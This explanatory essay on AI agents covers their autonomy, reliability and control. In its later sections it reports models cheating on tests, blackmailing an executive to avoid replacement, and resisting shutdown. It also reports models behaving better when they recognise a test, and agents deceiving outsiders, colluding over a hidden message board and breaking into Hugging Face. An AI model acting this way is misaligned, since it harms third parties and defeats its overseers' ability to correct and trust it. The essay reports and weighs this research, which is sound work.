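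Removing one fault from a learned system while keeping the rest of its behaviour is harder. A programmer can often find the faulty line, change it and see which other parts of the program use it. The nearest equivalent for a language model is suppressing an internal pattern, as Wang and colleagues did, but this is not yet reliable. When Li and colleagues took a pattern associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and suppressed it in one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. Better ways of reading models may make these repairs more precise. For now, developers who retrain a model to remove a fault also have to test it for new ones.

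## Is an AI agent still a tool?

A language model is hard to predict even when it only answers questions. It is harder to predict as an agent because each step changes the situation for the next. Agents also raise the question of whether the user is still directing them, which mostly doesn't arise with chatbots.

### Two meanings of "agent"

In a talk at Davos in January 2026, transcribed in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari called AI an agent and "not just another tool". A knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or commit murder. He said AI is a knife that can make this decision itself and also invent new kinds of knives. By the same reasoning, a printing press is a tool because it prints whatever pages the printer sets.

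Harari was most concerned about what this means for the law. Corporations, rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India count as legal persons, which can own property and go to court, but human executives or trustees make the decisions for them. He expects AI systems will soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit or run a corporation without a human making the decisions.

Margaryan was replying to an earlier interview in which Harari said nearly the same thing. She reserves "agent" for a being that acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity. The last two terms come from psychology and mean roughly that the being regulates its own conduct as it acts and can examine its own thoughts and motives. She says machines currently can do none of this, so the agent is the person, who uses AI as a tool. She also rejects the idea that people and AI collaborate,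 because collaborators need similar capacities for intention and moral responsibility.

Harari could accept most of this. He told his audience that AI systems have no mind and that there is no evidence they feel anything. When he says AI decides, he seems to mean that it determines what happens next without a human doing so, and Margaryan does not deny that software can do that.

Harari went further when he claimed that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. This is a claim about motives, and his speech gave no example of it. He also said that AI can learn and change by itself, but most language models keep the same weights after release until their developers train them again.

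His knife is also a poor comparison because choosing between salad and murder means choosing a purpose, whereas people normally give an agent its purpose and leave it to choose the means. Margaryan's description of a person pursuing their own goals with AI therefore fits the choice of purpose well but the choice of means less well. The head of the research group wants someone to handle her correspondence, a broad goal that leaves her secretary agent to decide which requests to turn down. Even if nobody settles whether machines have intentions, Harari and Margaryan still disagree about whether someone who sets only the goal is directing how the AI is used.

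### Who chooses the steps?

In October 2026, Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, argued that language models are automation and not tools, because nobody can wield them. Another programmer, Huahai (2026), reported this view and answered it the next day in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*.

Huahai replies that tools can automate too. No one directs each operation when a compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, and a spreadsheet recalculates its results by itself. People still use both as tools by choosing the input, examining the output and deciding what to do next. Huahai adds that an unpredictable tool is worse but still a tool. Hardcore Software's *232. From Typewriters to Transformers* similarly argues that every new tool automates more than the last one, and that people object mainly when they are attached to the task.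 Teachers once opposed typewriters in class because students would forget how to write by hand, as the essay's author admits he did.

Huahai is right that automation does not stop something from being a tool. A compiler chooses many intermediate steps that its user never looks at, but these steps matter only through the finished program, which should do what the source code says. An agent's steps can have effects of their own, and this matters for control. If someone asks an agent to cut the cost of a conference, it might cancel a speaker or move everyone to a cheaper flight, and the person may find out only when they see the new budget. A practical way to tell a tool from something more independent is therefore to ask who chooses the intermediate steps, at least those that affect anything besides the result.

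In Huahai's best example, a programmer asks a language model to explain some unfamiliar code, challenges the explanation, checks the source, tests a proposed change and rejects it. The programmer chooses every step, so the model is a tool by any reasonable definition. But this is an example of using a chatbot rather than an agent. Huahai also distinguishes skilled use of an instrument from delegating work without adequate understanding or oversight, and some uses of agents would count as that kind of delegation.

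Calling AI a tool also settles less about control than people expect. In *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, Elavsky (2025) agrees that AI is a tool but denies that how each person uses it is all that matters. Seatbelts save lives whether or not the driver is skilled, and cars made American cities very hard to get around on foot, which no driver chose. Even if people directed every AI agent perfectly, they could still lack collective control over the agents' combined effects.

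### Five levels of autonomy

People can hand an AI agent a few of the steps in a task or nearly all of them. Engineers have long had scales for how much is handed over, including a ten-level one for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes newer scales based on how well the agent performs, what role it plays or what role it leaves to the user. Scales based on the user's role are the most helpful for questions of control because they show what the person still decides.

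Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to rate the risks of agents that companies build for themselves. Feng and colleagues imagine a user asking an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. Only the user's role changes between levels, while the agent's model, software and task stay the same.

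| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when the user asks. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can pause it or request changes but cannot take over. |
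| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the sources, data and methods. It stops only when it needs something like a password or the user's approval of the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read a log of what it did and can switch it off. |

At levels 1 and 2 the user clearly directs the use, so the agent is a tool. At level 5 the user has only set a goal and kept an off switch, which hardly counts as directing. Levels 3 and 4 are harder to classify, because the answer depends largely on whether the user pays attention when the agent asks. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop reading what they approve. They also doubt that an agent can always tell which actions are serious enough to ask about. It can easily recognise a login screen, but the level 4 agent chooses one dataset over another without asking, even though that choice could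 change the report's conclusions.

Autonomy in this sense is separate from how much an agent can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy and can do very little harm. An agent with access to many programs might stop for the user's advice before each step. They conclude that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy however capable the model is, and they suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which a given agent will work.

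Certifying an agent's level of autonomy would be difficult. One proposal is to run the agent alone on a set of tasks and then add more and more help from a user until it succeeds. But a mediocre agent designed to run unattended would need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low autonomy rating even if in practice nobody supervised it.

### Proposals to build only tools

If developers can choose the level, they could also choose not to build agents at all. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on how to make very capable AI safe. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument that the institute had overlooked "tool AI", such as Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and shows the best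 one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as sharing a first step, in which they use the available data to calculate which action would do best on some measure. A tool then displays that action, with its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate these steps, they can build an AI that calculates the best action without carrying it out. A tool that needed more data could explain what it needed and let people decide whether to collect it. He believed that even AI with general human-level abilities could work like this, although he was not highly confident that the steps could always be separated.

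Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, thought people had exaggerated the importance of agents, though he did not rule them out. He pictured very capable AI as a large collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, instead of one mind with goals. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI could keep improving without an agent in charge. Agents would be one type of product among many. He acknowledged that bad actors could misuse these services and that the services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

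*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A forecast can change events, as when a predicted election result affects how people vote. To avoid this, the system could predict what would happen if it did not exist.

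Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, depending on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be highly intelligent and still unable to affect the world. Bengio and colleagues want their proposed Scientist AI to have intelligence without goals. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the risk was higher than people had agreed to accept. The paper is a research plan, so it is not yet known whether such a system would be as useful as an agent.

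It takes little work to turn a tool into an agent, which is a problem for all three proposals. A developer can make a language model into an agent by sending the commands it writes to other software, giving it the results and asking for the next step. Karnofsky was right that programmers could leave out the execution step, but anyone with access to the model can add it. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could do this to the Scientist AI by asking it how to achieve a goal and then telling it what happened after each action. They want security measures and laws to prevent this.

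Advice can also cause trouble when a person carries it out. Gwern Branwen's undated essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that a tool's summary might omit the most important drawback, and that people check answers less as they come to trust the source. Even Google Maps can make traffic worse when many drivers follow its directions, and no single driver can prevent the jam by choosing another road.

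### Will people choose agents anyway?

Branwen mainly argues that people will not be content with tools for long, even if tools are safer, because they usually want a result more than advice about how to get it. Someone who looks up a route, for example, would rather arrive without having to drive.

Human involvement also takes time. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, speeding up the AI's part can make the job at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if five hours of a ten-hour job are human checking, even an AI that worked instantly would only double the speed. The obvious way to save more time is to cut the checking. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, so a firm cannot have many people approving trades.

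In some fields people also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves suggested by several programs. From about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as a wrong click.

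Branwen thinks agents will also be more intelligent than tools, since they can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to work on a problem. An agent can also decide not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. Branwen grants that this holds only if the agent has learned when acting does not help. A chess agent might learn this by losing a few games, but an agent that handles a company's money might have to make some very expensive mistakes first.

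Drexler expected nearly the opposite. He argued that effective human oversight adds value instead of getting in the way, and that competition gives organisations little reason to hand over their strategic decisions. Branwen's argument suits trading, where speed is decisive, and chess, where the rules settle who has won. But when a company is deciding whether to enter a new market, taking a few more days for human thought does little harm. Bengio and colleagues agree with Branwen that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and conclude that governments will have to coordinate globally to resist this pressure.

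The products that companies have built since then mostly support Branwen. In 2012 Karnofsky said that practically all software worked as a tool or easily could. By 2025 Feng and colleagues named several agents that companies had released, including OpenAI's Operator, Cognition's Devin and Google's Deep Research, although they placed Operator only at level 2. In early 2026 an engineer working on the coding agent Amp wrote in Register Spill's newsletter *Joy & Curiosity #73* that his team was going to drop the extension that put Amp inside a programmer's text editor. The team no longer thought the editor, where programmers read and change code themselves, was the future. But this is one team with an agent to promote, so it is weak evidence of what users want.

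Some developers still choose to build tools. *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* (2026) describes SolveIt, an Answer.AI product that lets people edit the AI's responses and decide what to do next. Most workers also use AI fairly lightly, as Bick and colleagues found, so they have probably not handed much over to agents. Branwen allows for this, saying that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents while the pressure to use them continues. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because slow uptake can always be explained as a delay.

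Drexler's prediction has also held up better than the number of new agents might suggest. The agents that companies sell still get their goals from people. Users have handed over many of the steps, which is much less than handing over strategy. Some agents did go well beyond their tasks in 2026, however.

### How much can agents do unaided?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has AI models attempt them. Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results using the same logistic function as the spam filter, but with s = β(log *h* − log *t*), where *t* is how long the task takes a person and β reflects how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, s is 0 and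 the estimated chance of success is 50%, so METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, roughly 200 times GPT-4's. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

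The rate of growth is less certain than its direction. In METR's January 2026 figures, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

A 12-hour horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. Few managers would leave an employee alone with a day and a half's work at that failure rate, and a stricter standard, such as succeeding 80% of the time, gives a much shorter horizon. METR's tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, while in an office people often disagree about the goal, and a bad step can upset a customer.

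Time horizons measure what an agent can do, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels describe how much of that people let it do. But longer horizons make the lower levels harder to maintain. A user can follow every step of a three-minute task, but following every step of two days' worth of work would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save, so the user will be tempted to look only at the result.

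Anthropic has published a more direct measure of who leads the work, although it covers only one company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. This use of AI matters most to AI Futures' forecast.

The 26% figure may be too high. Anthropic, which reported it, has an interest in presenting Claude as capable. It also acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work, and their ratings may overstate Claude's contribution. The same bias would have raised February's figure too, so if the method stayed the same, the increase is probably real, even if its size is doubtful.

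The figure covers work that people supervised, so "leads" also does not mean that Claude worked alone. The percentage does not distinguish between kinds of supervision. Researchers could be choosing between Claude's proposals and redirecting it when they disagree, in which case they are still directing much of the work. Or they could be approving whatever it finishes, which would put them closer to level 4.

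## Do current models do as they are told in tests?

Whether a company should let Claude lead a quarter of its research depends on how often Claude does what people ask and what happens when it doesn't. Researchers can test both by giving a model the same task many times and changing one thing at a time.

### Reliability and average success

Most tests of agents report the share of tasks an agent completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller standard borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. It measures an agent's consistency (whether it gets the same result each time), its robustness to faults and changes of wording, its ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong, and its safety (how often it breaks a rule and how much harm this does).

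Their measure of consistency captures how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task, which an average success rate does not. If an agent completes a task in a share *p* of repeated attempts, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. Another completes each task in three out of five attempts, so its consistency is 0.04. Both have an average success rate of 60%, but users of the first agent can learn which tasks it fails and do those themselves.

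The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks, such as looking things up on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were.

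The models became much more accurate over the two years but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again. They handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers asked for the same thing in different words. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

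Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but not much better at identifying which answers were wrong. On the airline tasks, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The clearest improvement was in safety, where recent models broke fewer rules. Most violations were minor, but agents still charged or refunded customers the wrong amount.

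The researchers tested agents on only two sets of tasks, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and they relied on another model to judge whether an agent had broken a rule. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued that AI would spread slowly, and unreliable agents would help explain why. To guard against this bias, the researchers chose their measures before running the experiments.

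Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also say how they could be wrong. In *New Paper*, a newsletter post about an earlier version of the study, they calculate that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if reliability kept rising at the same rate. They doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think agents that work alone where mistakes are serious need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before their unpredictability stops mattering.

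### How small error rates add up

These numbers make more sense for a long job than for a single task, where they seem excessive. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% a step, the chance is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000. A job ten times as long needs about a tenth of the error rate per step to have the same chance of success.

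In real tasks, steps affect one another. An agent that runs a program and sees it crash can fix its mistake, which makes long jobs easier than the calculation suggests. But an agent that misreads the request at the start may get every later step wrong. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent, but it explains why someone who is happy with an agent's work on short tasks can be disappointed when they hand over a whole project.

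The severity of a mistake also matters. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures by agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and testers should examine everything an agent does during a task, not only the result. For example, an agent might send a guest's passport details to the wrong hotel before booking the right one. A test that checked only the booking would count this as a success.

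Rabanser and colleagues think the standard should depend on who checks the work. An assistant that fails unpredictably 10% of the time can be tolerable if a programmer reviews its suggestions, but it would be unacceptable if it issued refunds with nobody checking.

### Cheating on a task

An agent can fail at a task because it is unable to do it, because it does something that earns a good score but isn't what the user meant, or because it does something nobody permitted. Greater ability should reduce the first kind of failure, but it may make the other two worse, because a more capable agent can find more ways to earn the score or get past an obstacle.

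In June 2026, reward hacking made it difficult for METR (2026) to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a flaw in the test or used a method the task did not allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

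The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures, the usual rule, may understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. That rule is closer to what matters for a customer who needs working software, though, because a program that only appears to pass its tests is of little use.

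METR adds that the same model might cheat less if the task were worded differently. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Acting without permission

An agent that goes beyond what people permitted can harm someone else, while cheating on a coding task mostly spoils the result. In 2025 Anthropic tested for this by putting 16 models from several developers into invented office scenarios. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it with another model and that he was having an affair.

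Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it. Most models still sometimes blackmailed him when the researchers gave them no goal of their own and said that the replacement would have the same aims. The scenario was fictional, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

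The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still behave badly in some tests. A July 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presents four case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud, falsifying labels used to monitor AI, and coaching whistleblowers. Case studies show that such behavior can happen, but not how often.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, found more troubling behaviour by accident. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them. In 10 of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, which the test was never meant to involve. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public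 software project and deceived the people who maintained it. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, so these counts don't show that Mythos 5 does this 21% of the time. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

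AISI had also created unusual conditions. It had given the agents access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, as it often does to find out the most a model can do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, but people who hire a security tester do not usually have to forbid this. Nobody had suggested deception either, and some agents deceived outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

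The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice them until 28 July because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring then picked up unusual data leaving one of its systems, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

### Do models resist being switched off?

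In several tests, some models have interfered with attempts to switch them off. People may have caused this by giving the models conflicting instructions, which is a simpler explanation than Harari's claim that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the simpler explanation in 2025.

Researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. Obeying would stop it from finishing the work it had been given. With no earlier guidance about shutdown, the model went straight on to ask for the next problem in only 7% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers had warned it that it might be shut down and must allow this, it did so in 84%. When they also said that this instruction took precedence over all others, it complied every time, even when told that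 it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with the clearer instructions. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. The 7% figure makes Gemini look worse than it was, because the researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as resistance, including an attempt to submit its answers early. In many of the runs where Gemini did not comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

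This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive in these models. Palisade Research, whose earlier tests Rajamanoharan and Nanda followed up, largely agrees and says it never claimed that survival was the motive. It thinks the models were mostly trying to finish the task. But Palisade's own clearer instructions did not stop every model it tested from resisting. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs in their version of the test, so the result depends on details of wording that a user could easily get wrong.

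Nanda and his critics still disagree about how reassuring this is. Nanda argues that if people can set a model's priorities in ordinary language and it obeys them, the worst dangers become much easier to avoid. His critics reply that a model doesn't need a drive to survive in order to resist being switched off. Shutdown would prevent it from completing almost any task, so the more persistently a model pursues its tasks, the more often it will have a reason to avoid shutdown. People can forbid it to resist, but they cannot list every other unwanted action that might help with a task.

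For someone who needs the off switch to work, whether the model complies matters more than why. The clearer instructions worked very well, but only because the researchers already knew which conflict to resolve. Even 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs cannot prove that a model will always comply. When a test finds no failures, statisticians put the highest plausible failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of runs, which here is 0.3%. That rate is low for one person using one model, but it would mean thousands of failures if people gave such orders millions of times. The estimate also applies only to situations like the one tested.

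### Do these tests prove too much?

A year before AISI's own incident, researchers there criticised much of the evidence that models "scheme", meaning they secretly pursue goals their makers do not want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this evidence to 1970s research that seemed to show apes learning human language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to prove that apes could do so with a chimp named Nim. When he studied the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

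Summerfield and colleagues think researchers studying AI also rely too much on striking anecdotes. In the best-known one, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and operated it for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies have no proper comparison. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions and treated those answers as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the models may just have been following instructions. In another, on cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although they may just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 cheated in 74% of games in that study.

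A frightening scenario can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but is also given information that another is better. Nobody would worry if it sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other, but the same inconsistency looks like a threat to humanity when the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting down. They also object to words such as "pretending", which appears 137 times in one paper, because a model that can play any role may have no real identity behind the pretence.

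One study they criticize uses the same blackmail plot as Anthropic's. Its researchers say they ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The criticism is convincing against using the 96% figure to predict what AI will do in a real office, but it does not refute the narrower conclusion that safety training failed to prevent blackmail when the pressure was strong enough. Engineers also test bridges and aircraft under loads they hope never to see, but they normally know how those loads compare with ordinary use. Nobody yet knows how the blackmail scenario compares with ordinary use of AI.

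The AISI runs are harder to dismiss on these grounds. The people the agents tried to deceive were real, and AISI reported how many runs had nothing happen. But its evidence is still only a few connected events, and it cannot tell when the agents were treating the outside world as real and when they were treating it as part of the exercise.

### Can models recognise a test?

An invented scenario can make a model look worse than it is, but a test can also overstate how well a model behaves if it behaves well only when it detects a test. In a version of Anthropic's blackmail study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those where it described the situation as a test.

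This does not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, since something else might have affected both. The earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly.

Summerfield and colleagues doubt that "evaluation awareness" is the right name for this. In the study they discuss, models read transcripts of conversations and could often tell which ones came from tests. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without detecting whether its own computer is indoors. They are right about the word, but a system doesn't need awareness to behave differently when it is tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and made the engine run cleaner during them. Engineers designed the software to do this, but a language model could learn to do something similar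 in training without anyone intending it.

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test it was in. It still found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and told METR, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something more dangerous. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A model that behaves well would get the same score as one that hides its misbehaviour perfectly. METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

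### Can developers correct bad behaviour?

Developers can reduce many of these failures once they know about them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a short set of rules against covert behaviour before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

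AI can now do some of this corrective work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that retrains models with little human help. The agent reduced flattery, political bias and compliance with some disguised harmful requests.

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking, invented facts and cheating on tasks, mostly in small models with publicly available weights. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked its scores on three to five tests. They kept trying for up to 48 hours.

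For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one each method closed. To stop the agents from improving results on one test at the expense of the others, they combined these figures using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 50% of the gap on one test and none on another would therefore score 0, while an ordinary average would give 25%. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

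For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times the size. This is much better evidence than a high score on the tests the agents were trying to improve. But the failures did not disappear, and in two runs on flattery, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

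The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, so a weaker model may be able to usefully help correct a stronger one.

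All of this depends on having a good test for the failure. Before July 2026, AISI had no test for whether an agent would deceive strangers outside a simulated network, because it had not expected an agent to do so. Chen, Wen and Kirchner originally titled their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers have already described well. They did not check whether the improvements would last if developers then trained the models extensively on other tasks.

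Chen and colleagues found that the agents doing the correcting also misbehaved, cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). They excluded these attempts from their reported results. In most of them, the agent only resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that checked its proposals.

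## Did people lose control of AI agents in the 2026 incidents?

Two weeks before agents in AISI's tests tried to deceive strangers on the internet, hundreds of agents at OpenAI worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. Both cases began as tests of how well models can hack, but the group at OpenAI was much larger, and OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over.

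### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a named flaw and retrieve hidden text called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that agents were told to use only the named flaw and that any other method would count as a failure. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

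Many of the tasks were impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into using the named flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and let some of them run for days. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Of the agents that joined the attack, about 95% used a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, because it wanted to find out what the models could do.

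On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place in OpenAI's systems where it could leave a note for other agents, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in five days. They shared ways to cheat, gave one another jobs and found a way onto the internet.

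On 10 July, one of the agents found working Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed online. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others left their own tasks to join in. About 700 took part. They ran commands on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's internal messaging system.

The attack faded early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so this was presumably luck. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but it did not know who was running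 them.

Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research computers. On 19 July a security alert led staff to them, and OpenAI began stopping the tests. It linked them to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and announced this the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked for the login details its agents had used to be cancelled and learned that those details no longer worked.

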